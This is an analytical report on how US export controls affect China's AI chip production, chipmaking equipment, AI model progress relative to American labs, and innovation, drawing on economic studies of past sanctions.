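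If SMIC used 60,000 wafers a month entirely for the Ascend 950 and got 30 good dies from each, a figure American Affairs uses, it would make 21.6 million dies a year. At two dies per chip, that is enough for 10.8 million chips, seven times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. SMIC can clearly supply wafers for more chips than Huawei has memory for. But those 10.8 million chips would have only as much computing power as about 5.4 million H100s, less than a quarter of Nvidia's output, and SMIC would have to stop making advanced phone chips. So the equipment bans would still leave China well behind even if the memory shortage ended.

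Patel and colleagues are therefore optimistic about dies but not about finished chips. They expected CXMT to make enough HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips in 2026. They thought Huawei could have made over 5 million with unlimited HBM. Their lower figure is close to Epoch AI's figure for chips with Chinese HBM, but the two aren't independent, because Epoch AI used SemiAnalysis's estimates of CXMT's capacity.

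They were too pessimistic about slower memory. They expected Huawei to make fewer than a million chips without more foreign HBM, and dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei then designed the 950PR around it. The chip is meant for prefill, the processing of prompts, and makes up half of Epoch AI's total for 2026. Whether it gets around the HBM ban depends on the task. With 1.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, it is useful for processing prompts but generates text less than half as fast as an H100.

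*The $100 Billion Question* (2026), by the research firm TechInsights, argues that China could get reasonable yields and large volumes if SMIC doubled its wafer output and designers combined small dies in one package. Epoch AI accepts much of this and disagrees mostly about what the chips should be measured against. These chips might meet much of Chinese demand, which is what matters commercially, but Nvidia used the same methods with better dies and moved further ahead. TechInsights leaves open whether the approach would make China competitive worldwide.

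### China's toolmakers and its stock of foreign machines

SMIC's capacity depends on machines it bought abroad. Chinese customs records analysed in Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* show that China imported more than $42 billion of chipmaking equipment from Japan and $35 billion from the Netherlands between 2020 and 2025. Direct imports from the United States fell by over a third in 2025, to about $2 billion, while imports from Singapore rose to $5.7 billion and imports from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion.

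The decline in equipment shipped from the United States is misleading, because Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA now build many of their machines in Southeast Asia. The three companies earned almost $19 billion from China in their 2025 financial years. These figures also include equipment for older chips, much of which needs no licence, so they are a better measure of China's dependence on foreign machines than of evasion.

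ASML's sales are the clearest sign of stockpiling. China accounted for 41% of the value of the machines ASML sold in 2024, when buyers expected tighter rules, and about 20% in 2026. Patel and colleagues blame the stockpiling on the delay between American controls and the matching Dutch and Japanese ones, which gave Chinese companies months to place rush orders. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* describes another gap, which was that some advanced DUV machines were off limits only to named Chinese companies, so others could keep buying them.

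A stockpile of machines lasts longer than a stockpile of memory, but it needs spare parts and skilled engineers. Chinese factories have been hiring outside engineers and buying parts on the grey market to prepare for losing ASML's help. The original MATCH Act would have banned servicing at several leading Chinese chipmakers, which could have reduced the output of advanced chips much sooner than a ban on new machines.

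Chinese toolmakers have grown quickly. Naura, the largest, had revenue of 27.1 billion yuan ($4 billion) in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 6.05 billion in all of 2020. By 2025 it was the fifth-largest toolmaker in the world. Domestic equipment made up 35% of Chinese chipmakers' equipment purchases that year, up from about 10% three years earlier, Tom's Hardware reports. The share was over 40% for etching and deposition but only 18% for lithography, and most of the domestic lithography machines were for older chips and packaging.

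Those figures are for a protected home market. Worldwide, Chinese companies' share of deposition equipment rose from 2% in 2019 to 7% in 2024, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Domestic machines can also produce fewer usable chips at first. Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that SMIC and CXMT lost significant yield by using them. Both companies kept using them, and chipmakers share their production data with local suppliers to help them improve. The bans therefore hurt chipmakers' yields, but they also help Chinese toolmakers learn.

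China is starting to make its own immersion DUV lithography machines. A state-owned company, Aishengna, reportedly planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML delivers roughly 130 a year. The first ones are for testing, and Japanese suppliers still make many of the critical parts. A prototype from one of the teams that joined Aishengna resembled an ASML model from 2008. If the new machines prove reliable, China could expand its 7 nm production without ASML, which would weaken the DUV controls considerably. But they wouldn't let SMIC print lines as fine as EUV machines can.

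### The EUV prototype

China also has a prototype that produces EUV light. A team in Shenzhen completed it in early 2025, but as of August 2026 it hadn't exposed a wafer. According to a report summarised by TrendForce (2025), former ASML engineers built it using ideas from ASML's machines and worked under false names to keep the project secret. The government wants it to produce chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

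The power of the light is one obstacle, because a weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer. ASML's production machines have sources of about 600 watts, while one Chinese research group has reached around 100 watts. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt source made mostly from Chinese parts. At one fortieth of ASML's power, it would need 40 seconds for an exposure that takes ASML's machines one second. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts the source three to five years from mass production.

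Besides a powerful light source, China would need extremely smooth mirrors, nearly flawless masks, machines to write those masks, and light-sensitive coatings that work with EUV. All of these have to work together for months at a time. ASML shipped its first sample EUV machines in 2006, but TSMC and Samsung didn't use EUV for mass production until 2019. China's engineers know that the method works and have former ASML staff to help them, so they may need less time, but they can't buy from ASML's suppliers.

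Experts disagree about China's EUV prospects. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years, and that some see the announcements partly as an attempt to persuade the United States to lift its controls. American Affairs describes a best case in which a Huawei-led group makes small numbers of chips below 5 nm by 2027, but this relies on unverified accounts that the prototype is further along than reported. Until the prototype has exposed a wafer, there is little reason to expect EUV to increase China's supply of AI chips before 2030.

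### Was faster localisation the main effect?

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, argues in *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* that the controls' "principal effect" has been to help China replace foreign suppliers. Good evidence supports this. Before the controls tightened, Chinese toolmakers had only 10 to 15% of their home market despite years of subsidies, because chipmakers preferred better foreign machines. The controls made foreign suppliers unreliable, which gave chipmakers that had ignored local toolmakers a reason to help them improve.

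The controls may not have caused all the growth in Chinese toolmakers' market share. Chinese officials have been telling chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new factories from domestic suppliers, and a worldwide memory shortage has led CXMT and others to expand. The domestic share also rises when companies stop stockpiling foreign machines, as they did after 2024. CSIS itself thinks the gains probably came mostly from equipment for older chips and accepts that the controls have kept China from going much beyond 7 nm.

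For AI chips, the restrictions on foreign supply have so far mattered more than China's efforts to replace it. Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough HBM, Huawei would have produced over 5 million 910C chips in 2026 instead of about 300,000. Even half that increase would be a larger effect than anything Chinese toolmakers have achieved in advanced production. Another CSIS analysis, *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, concludes that Chinese efforts haven't meaningfully narrowed the gap in lithography and that SMIC made its 7 nm chips on stockpiled ASML machines.

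CSIS's claim is more convincing as a forecast. Multipatterning and HBM both require etching and deposition machines, which Chinese toolmakers have improved more than any other equipment. If CXMT reaches good yields with domestic equipment, the controls will have helped create the industry that ends the memory shortage. American and allied governments could slow that by restricting parts and servicing as well as complete machines, but this would also give Chinese chipmakers another reason to stop buying American and allied equipment.

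## Have the bans slowed Chinese AI models?

The bans have left Chinese companies with fewer and slower chips, but it is harder to tell whether Chinese AI models are worse as a result. Developers can partly make up for a lack of compute by using better methods or learning from American models. The best Chinese models have usually been several months behind the best American ones, and some of that gap would probably exist even without the bans.

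### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. It combines models' results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score and finds the last day when the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag is the time between those two days, so it grows daily until a better Chinese model comes out. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024, so the lag reached its 14-month maximum. In December 2025 no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the lag was about eight months.

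Measuring the gap in months can hide a big difference in ability. If a Chinese model has just matched the best American one and an American lab then releases something far better, the gap in scores is immediately large, but the lag in months starts from zero. This may have happened in early 2026. From January to May, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and eight points, according to Epoch AI. These figures are a rough guide to the Chinese gap, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. But Epoch AI estimates that the top score has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that pace eight points would take about seven months to gain.

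The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), treats models like students sitting an exam. It assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(difficulty − ability))

It then finds the abilities that best fit the results. By this method, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind in spring 2026, though it seemed only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report. V4 Pro solved 97% of the problems from one mathematics competition, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 100%. On a software test that CAISI keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, so the eight-month estimate is more believable.

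The gap seemed to have almost closed in July 2026, when the Beijing start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that the model came third in a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis and beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's own tests. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*.

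Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking than the best American models. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit known flaws, it never gained full control of the target program. The best American models did so about 20 times.

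By December 2026 the top Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked twelfth on Artificial Analysis's list with a score of 47, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) explains that Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in late October, adding real software engineering, scientific research and more private questions. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth under the old tests, so most of its fall came from the new ones, which probably exposed a gap that the old tests had missed. Just before the change, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) had put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Such percentages can be misleading, because two models that both solve nearly everything on an easy test can differ greatly on hard work.

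All these measures also date each model by its public release. A comment on an AI forum, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, notes that Anthropic already had its Mythos model in February 2026, while Chinese labs probably release models within weeks of finishing them. If so, the true lag is longer than the published one.

### Signs of a shortage

Chinese developers have complained about a shortage of compute for years. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI devoted huge amounts of compute to next-generation research, while serving customers used up most of Alibaba's.

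Moonshot ran short of computing capacity to serve Kimi K3 when it launched the model. That alone is weak evidence of the bans' effect, since popular launches strain American companies' capacity too. In February 2025, OpenAI made many customers wait for GPT-4.5 because it had run out of GPUs.

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, or about one major model every six months. On 26 November 2026, Reuters cited people familiar with the company as saying that this interval could reach twelve months or more if Moonshot lost all its overseas compute (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Kimi K4 would then arrive around the middle of 2027.

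Moonshot is unusually exposed to the November 2026 rule on remote access because it rents the chips it trains on and prefers foreign suppliers. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for developing K3. According to 陳 (2026), in *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期*, Chinese data centres can't make up the shortfall. Moonshot has already cancelled a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia and is now looking for capacity in Europe.

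A longer interval between releases would put Moonshot further behind on average, even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose American models improve steadily and each Kimi model is three months behind at release. With six months between releases, Moonshot's lag grows from three months to nine before the next model comes out, and averages six. With twelve months between releases, the lag grows from three months to fifteen and averages nine. The national gap would widen less, because other Chinese labs could release something better in the meantime. Gul (2026) counts dozens of Chinese developers strong enough to matter in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*.

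The delay at Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is weaker evidence about chips. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so by the time of Reuters' report. One source partly blamed American companies' safeguards against copying their models. The remote-access rule had been in force for only a week, so it can hardly have caused the delay, though it could push the release into 2027. In the meantime, Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and says its new design lets it match models about three times its size.

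### Strong models from small training runs

Epoch AI's data for 2025 show a weaker relationship between compute and model quality than there would be if compute alone determined quality. In that case, American models should have been far ahead of Chinese ones, because they were trained on far more compute.

| Model | Country | Release | Operations used in training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | US | February | 3.3 × 10^25 | 141.6 |
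| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | China | May | 4.0 × 10^24 | 141.8 |
| Grok 4 | US | July | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | August | 4.9 × 10^24 | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 | US | August | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.1 |

The updated DeepSeek-R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with about an eighth of the compute. Kimi K2 Thinking came within three points of Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the compute. The figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, but errors in them are unlikely to account for differences this large. OpenAI, an American lab with plenty of chips, also trained a good model, gpt-oss-120b, with little compute, so efficiency isn't limited to companies under a ban.

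These training runs needed only a tiny share of the chips available to Chinese companies. If an H100 reaches 40% of its top speed on 16-bit numbers, 2,000 of them could train Kimi K2 Thinking in two months. Chinese companies can use the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s. The bans can't have prevented runs of this size, though they may have discouraged much larger ones.

DeepSeek made this efficiency famous in January 2025 with the original R1. The surprise wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks, Gul recalls, and many people concluded that the chip bans had failed. But DeepSeek had trained the model underlying R1 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, so R1's success was poor evidence about the stricter rules that followed. R1 was also slightly behind the frontier, scoring 139 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 143 for OpenAI's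 o1, released a month earlier.

祁 argues that Chinese labs came close to the best American models with far less compute by improving their algorithms, model designs and training methods. Researchers still need chips to find such improvements, because they have to test which new methods work.

Better methods can turn a shortage of compute into a delay. If they reduce the compute needed for a given result by the same factor every year, a lab with less compute can match a richer one after

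delay in years = log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly factor)

If the yearly factor is six, a lab with a third of its rival's compute would be about seven months behind, and one with a tenth would be about 15 months behind. The formula assumes that the lab with less compute learns every new method immediately and that both labs use the same share of their chips for training. China has well under a third of the American total, so its best models are closer to the frontier than the formula would predict. Its labs may concentrate their chips on fewer projects, or they may have benefited from American models.

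### Learning from American models

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. This saves compute because the developer doesn't have to generate as many failed attempts to find a good answer. Answers that include the reasoning steps are especially useful.

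Chinese developers have distilled American models on a large scale. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents carried by AsiaOne, found Chinese organisations using increasingly sophisticated methods to train on American models' output. In September 2026 Anthropic said that nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models appeared to come from distillation campaigns, and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among the companies involved. It linked more than 23 million of those exchanges to Moonshot, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

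How much the models gained from this is disputed. A report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's performance came from distillation and attributes it to original improvements in the model's architecture. According to The Decoder, K3's poor results at hacking support the accusation, but K3 would also have done badly if Moonshot had used less compute to train it on hacking.

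If each of the 200 million exchanges in Anthropic's count contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 400 billion, or less than 3% of the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used to train V3. By this rough estimate, Chinese labs must still do most of the training themselves. Distillation is more useful in the later stages, when a fairly small number of good examples can greatly improve a model's reasoning.

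If distillation has helped as much as the committee believes, it has hidden some of the effect of the chip bans, because Chinese labs have benefited indirectly from American compute. It also makes recent delays hard to interpret. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their safeguards at about the same time as the US government restricted rented chips. Constantin reports that Moonshot has responded by distilling Google's and Meta's models instead.

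### Experiments and users

A company short of chips can still protect the final training run of its next flagship model, so the shortage may affect other work first. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips to serve users, 10% for the final run and 30% for experiments. If it loses a fifth of its chips but keeps the same number for users and the final run, its experiments lose two thirds of theirs. The next model may come out on time and do well on benchmarks, but the company will have tested far fewer ideas for the one after that. Justin Lin's complaint suggests Alibaba was already making this kind of choice.

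Companies rarely publish how many experiments they run, so outsiders cannot measure this loss directly. It could be the most important effect of the bans if progress comes mainly from better methods. Chinese labs can copy published or leaked methods, but would have more trouble getting ahead.

Running AI models for users is easier to move to Chinese chips than training them. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes a Chinese analyst who says that Huawei's and Cambricon's processors can already handle many of the tasks involved in running models. Another analyst, Xiang Ligang, expects the gap between the best Chinese and US models to persist because large training clusters cost so much, but thinks China could match or beat the United States at making practical AI cheap enough for wide use. More than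 700 million people in China had used generative AI by June 2026, so a shortage of chips to serve them would affect far more people than a delay to a top model.

Publishing a model's weights also helps, because customers abroad can then run it on chips that its developer can't buy. CAISI, for example, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on H200s and B200s in the cloud. It found the model cheaper to use than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks. That result is evidence of an efficient design and low prices, but a company can charge little for a model and still lack the chips to serve everyone who wants it.

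### What would have happened without the bans?

The effect of the bans is the difference between today's Chinese models and the ones China would have if its companies had been free to buy chips and memory since October 2022. No study has isolated that difference. There is also no good baseline, because Epoch AI's index begins in January 2023, three months after the first AI chip ban.

Comparing the gap at different times doesn't help much either. Bloomberg Intelligence figures show that the gap fell to 6% in June 2026, from an average of 10 to 15% over the year before (ChinaTechNews, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the British government's AI Security Institute also found that the lag in hacking skills had shortened to four to seven months, from six to ten through most of 2025. Chinese models were catching up while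 most of the bans were in force, but with more chips they might have caught up sooner, or even taken the lead.

Money is another possible explanation for the gap. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as summarised by Caixin Global (2026), put private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion, and Chinese labs would probably have bought fewer chips than American ones even in an open market. But the effects of investment and the bans are hard to separate, since investors may have put less into Chinese labs because those labs couldn't buy the best chips. A lack of researchers is a less convincing explanation, since China produced 41% of top AI papers, according to the same index.

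Being able to buy Nvidia's chips freely wasn't enough to put the French company Mistral ahead of Alibaba. Mistral's Medium 3 model of May 2025 scored 135 on Epoch AI's index, while a model that Alibaba had released a week earlier scored 139. But Mistral is much smaller than Alibaba, so its lower score doesn't show that Alibaba would have gained little from more chips.

The bans could have widened the gap between American and Chinese models even when Chinese labs had enough chips for their own plans. Without the bans, Chinese chip orders would have drawn on the same limited supplies of memory and packaging, so American labs might have had fewer chips and made slower progress.

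Chinese companies' behaviour is some evidence that the bans have slowed their progress. They have smuggled in chips and rented others abroad at considerable expense and risk, which they would have little reason to do if better methods could fully replace the missing compute. But this doesn't show how many months they have lost.

The latest rule will take time to affect releases, because the chips that a lab loses this winter would have trained models for release in 2027. Comparing Moonshot with Z.ai may then provide a better test of whether the bans slow Chinese models. Both face the same safeguards against distillation, but Moonshot depends heavily on foreign data centres, while Z.ai has started to use its own, built with Chinese chips. If Moonshot's releases slow much more than Z.ai's, the most likely reason will be the loss of foreign compute. The comparison will be less useful if Moonshot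 finds enough chips in Europe to replace those it loses.

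## Do export bans make the target innovate more?

A ban can hold Chinese companies back now and still speed them up later, if it pushes them to invent what they can no longer buy. Huawei's spending on research and development (R&D) kept growing after the United States put it on the Entity List in 2019, but more slowly than before. It rose 23% in three years, from 131.6 billion yuan in 2019 to 161.5 billion in 2022, according to Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*. Between 2015 and 2018, it had grown by 70%. These figures don't show whether Huawei would have spent more or less without the ban.

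Economists usually approach this problem with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that firms hit by a ban filed 10 patents a year before it and 16 a year afterwards, while similar firms that escaped it went from 8 to 11. The affected firms gained 6. The others gained 3, presumably for reasons that had nothing to do with the ban, such as economic growth. The estimated effect of the ban is therefore

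(16 − 10) − (11 − 8) = 3 patents a year

The method allows for the affected firms having filed more patents to begin with, but it assumes that both sets of firms would have gained the same amount without the ban. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether patent filings in the two sets followed similar trends in the years before the ban. Finding firms that are similar enough is hard because governments choose their targets for a reason.

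### The goods that escaped a 2007 rule

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes an unusually good comparison between goods controlled by an older American rule and goods dropped from its draft. In 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to require licences for 77 categories of goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. After companies objected, it dropped 18 categories and kept 59 in the final rule of June 2007. The controlled goods included lathes, ball bearings, jet engines and instruments for testing chip wafers. The dropped goods included textile machinery, gear-cutting machines and optical tools for inspecting wafers.

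Liu and colleagues compared Chinese firms that had imported controlled goods before 2007 with firms that had imported only the dropped ones, and followed both groups until 2013.

| Outcome for importers of controlled goods | Change relative to the comparison firms |
|---|---|
| Controlled goods imported from the United States | −89.5% |
| Controlled goods imported from all countries | −55.4% |
| R&D spending | +49.1% |
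| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to controlled goods | +65.1% |
| Active inventors | +30.4% |

The firms couldn't fully replace American goods with imports from elsewhere. They filed more patents in both controlled and unrelated fields. Private companies account for nearly all of the increase in patents, though the sample has too few state-owned firms to show much about them.

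Some of these percentages are large because the starting numbers were small. The average firm filed about a quarter of a patent application a year, so a 41% rise is roughly one extra application a year for every ten firms. The R&D figure is also less certain, because about two thirds of the firms reported no R&D in a typical year, and the formula Liu and colleagues used to include these zeros can give different percentages depending on the unit of money. A simpler measure, the share of firms doing any R&D, rose by 3.6 percentage points from 32%.

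Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with different comparison groups. When they paired each affected firm with a closely similar one, they could no longer distinguish the rise in R&D from zero. When they weighted the comparison group to match the affected firms' earlier history, they could no longer distinguish the rise in total patents from zero. The increase in patents related to controlled goods held up in both checks, so it is their firmest result on innovation.

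Liu and colleagues also looked at Chinese firms that supplied controlled goods to the affected importers. These suppliers' related patents rose by 361%, from about 0.02 a year per firm to about 0.09, or around 95 extra applications a year across the 1,321 affected suppliers. Their R&D spending and their patents in other fields didn't clearly change. The increase may be exaggerated because the suppliers were identified from tax invoices of 2014, the earliest available. A firm that developed a substitute after 2007 and won customers with it by 2014 would count as a supplier for the whole period.

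The importers innovated more, but their sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7% relative to the comparison firms. Some of the extra R&D presumably went into recreating things they used to buy.

### Firms that lost American partners

The Entity List restricts sales to particular organisations, whatever they want to buy, and its effects look quite different. In *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank working paper, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) identified 182 listed Chinese firms in a worldwide patent database. They compared firms added to the list between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms in the same sector that had similar patent histories. This matching was essential because listed firms had averaged 81 patent applications a year, compared with 14 for other Chinese firms that patented regularly.

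After being listed, firms filed 9.9% fewer patents than the firms they were matched with. The drop was 14.0% when Cao and colleagues gave more weight to frequently cited patents. Patent applications abroad fell by about 16%, but some of that may reflect lost foreign sales, since a company has less reason to protect an invention in a market it can't enter.

The firms joined the list in different years, so a simple difference-in-differences calculation can compare newly listed firms with firms listed earlier. If the earlier firms are still losing patents, this comparison understates the decline among the newer ones. Cao and colleagues therefore also ran a version that compared listed firms only with firms not yet on the list. The estimated fall grew to about 24%, though with a wide margin of error.

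Listed firms that had worked with American inventors filed about 19% fewer patents after listing, while firms that had never done so filed about 56% more, mostly because they applied for patents in years when they would otherwise have filed none. Cao and colleagues conclude that losing American collaborators explains the decline, which is plausible because listed firms used fewer American inventors afterwards. But firms with American co-inventors may also have depended more on American parts and software, and the patent data can't separate the effect of losing those from the effect of losing collaborators.

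The fall in total patent applications was close to zero among firms that ranked in the top tenth of their industry by number of patents held.

Unlisted firms felt the effects too. Those working in the same technical fields as important listed firms filed about 7% fewer patents, and again the loss fell on firms with American collaborators. Cao and colleagues then used citations to trace which fields build on which. If a tenth of the citations to a field's patents came from sanctioned fields, firms there filed about 5% more patents. If a tenth of a field's own citations went to sanctioned fields, they filed about 5% fewer. The gain was therefore upstream, among those whose ideas the sanctioned fields use. (The paper's conclusion puts it downstream, which contradicts the table.)

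### More research, or smaller companies?

Other studies of the Entity List disagree with Cao and colleagues and with one another. Several found that listed firms raised their R&D intensity, meaning R&D divided by total assets. Hayakawa and Yang suspected that falling assets might explain the increase. A company with assets of 100 that spends 5 on R&D has an intensity of 5%. If its assets shrink to 94 and its R&D spending stays the same, its intensity rises to 5.3%.

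One study compared companies on China's stock markets that joined the Entity List between 2018 and 2022 with similar companies that weren't on it. Assets fell by about 6% after companies joined the list, though this fall disappeared under a different method. R&D spending didn't clearly change, and neither method showed an increase. The main estimates leave room for a modest fall in R&D spending or a rise of a few per cent, but not for a rise close to the 49% that followed the 2007 rule. However, they mostly cover the first year after a company joined the list, and a research programme can take longer than that to grow.

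Listed companies also got about a quarter more in government subsidies in that first year. The increase went mainly to companies facing a presumption of denial. Companies whose suppliers could still apply for licences case by case built up inventories instead. Both the subsidies and the inventories would help a company keep its research going without expanding it.

Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025), in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, reached a more positive conclusion about companies added to the Entity List by the end of 2023. They found that listed companies filed more patents and each spent 195 to 248 million yuan more on R&D, compared with average spending of 684 million. But their main patent estimates don't compare each company with its own past, and listed companies filed about twice as many patents as others on average, so some of the apparent effect could be a difference that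 existed before they were listed. Separate year-by-year estimates, which do follow companies over time, point in the same direction.

They also found that shares in the listed companies' Chinese suppliers rose about 3.5% more around the announcement than the market would predict. Investors evidently expected these suppliers to take over business from American ones. It is less clear whether the suppliers became more inventive. The abstract of the January 2025 draft reports an increase in their patents, but the results section reports a decrease. A later summary by Liu, Ruan and Zheng reports an increase led by state-owned firms, whereas private firms drove the response to the 2007 rule.

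Companies may also file more patents but worse ones. *Trading Quality for Quantity?* (2025) examines 2,891 Chinese manufacturers between 2015 and 2023 and finds this pattern among those under export controls. Quality fell mainly in state-owned companies and in fields that Chinese industrial policy didn't favour. State-owned companies have good reason to show officials that they are responding to sanctions, and filing patents is an easy way to do it.

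The financial damage may also be larger than samples of publicly traded companies suggest. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) covers public and private companies up to 2024. It finds that being put on the export-control list cut companies' revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and assets by 36%, but didn't noticeably threaten their survival. After such a loss, a company that had spent 10% of its revenue on R&D would have to spend 24% of what remained to maintain its research budget. Subsidies can cover the difference for a while, but Hayakawa and Yang doubt that the Chinese government can afford them indefinitely as the list grows.

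### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What the United States restricted | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, importers | 59 categories of goods, 2007 | More R&D and patents |
| Liu and colleagues, suppliers | The same goods | More patents related to those goods |
| Cao and colleagues | Sales to firms listed 2013–2019 | Fewer and less-cited patents |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Sales to firms listed 2018–2022 | No clear change in R&D |
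| Liu, Ruan and Zheng | Sales to firms listed by 2023 | More R&D and patents |
| *Trading Quality for Quantity?* | Sales to firms listed 2018–2023 | More patents of lower quality |

Part of the disagreement is probably real, because a ban on a product and a ban on a company create different opportunities for local suppliers. If no Chinese buyer can get an American machine, a local firm that develops a substitute can sell it to a whole industry. If only one company is cut off, its rivals keep buying the American machine, and the local firm has one customer. The difference is smaller if that customer is as big as Huawei.

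*The Impact of the US–China Trade War on Chinese Innovation* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese firms more exposed to American tariffs filed fewer patents. Tariffs reduce what Chinese companies earn from an invention by making it harder to sell abroad, whereas a ban on exports to China can increase what an invention earns there by removing foreign competitors. This would explain why suppliers benefit more consistently than the companies that lose their inputs.

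The kind of loss matters too. A company that can no longer buy a machine may still have an old one to study, and it knows what the replacement has to do. When it loses an experienced co-inventor, it also loses knowledge that may not be written down. If Cao and colleagues are right about collaborators, a ban that leaves researchers free to work together should do less harm to Chinese innovation than one that separates them.

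The chip rules of October 2022 combine these features. They restrict product exports to a whole country, as the 2007 rule did, and also bar Americans from helping advanced Chinese factories. Companies such as SMIC are on the Entity List as well. None of the studies in the table isolates the effect of the 2022 rules on innovation. That would be hard to do because every advanced Chinese chipmaker came under the rules at once, leaving no similar Chinese company for comparison.

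Suppliers outside the United States may have weakened China's incentive to innovate at first. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) found that exports of chipmaking equipment from the EU, Japan and Singapore increased after the United States imposed its own controls on the chip supply chain. A chipmaker that can still buy a Japanese etching machine has less reason to put up with an unproven Chinese one.

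### What a patent can show

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention, in return for publishing how it works. Patent counts are a convenient measure of innovation because the records cover millions of inventions over many years. But a small change to a bearing counts as much as a new way to make transistors, and the counts miss some of companies' most valuable knowledge, which they keep secret.

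Researchers have ways to improve on simple patent counts. Cao and colleagues use the number of citations a patent receives within three years, divided by the average for patents from the same field, year and patent office. Liu and colleagues looked at applications that the patent office later granted, and found that these also increased after 2007. Chinese law requires a patented invention to be new worldwide, so simple copying is a less likely explanation for the increase. Hayakawa and Yang prefer R&D spending because companies can change it faster than they can produce patents, but it measures effort, including effort that fails.

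None of these measures shows whether a factory can make a leading-edge chip at a reasonable cost. That depends on hundreds of process steps working together, and on engineers who know what to adjust when something goes wrong. A foundry could hold many lithography patents and still lose most of its dies to defects. For chips, better evidence would be yields, wafer output and the number of functioning memory stacks, though companies hide these figures and analysts have to try to estimate them.

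*How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge* (Blanding and Wen, 2026) warns that restricting critical technologies can spur the breakthroughs that sanctions are meant to prevent. Wen also co-wrote the 2007 study, which provides evidence that patents rose but doesn't test whether any of them was a breakthrough. It also leaves open whether the extra innovation made companies more productive.

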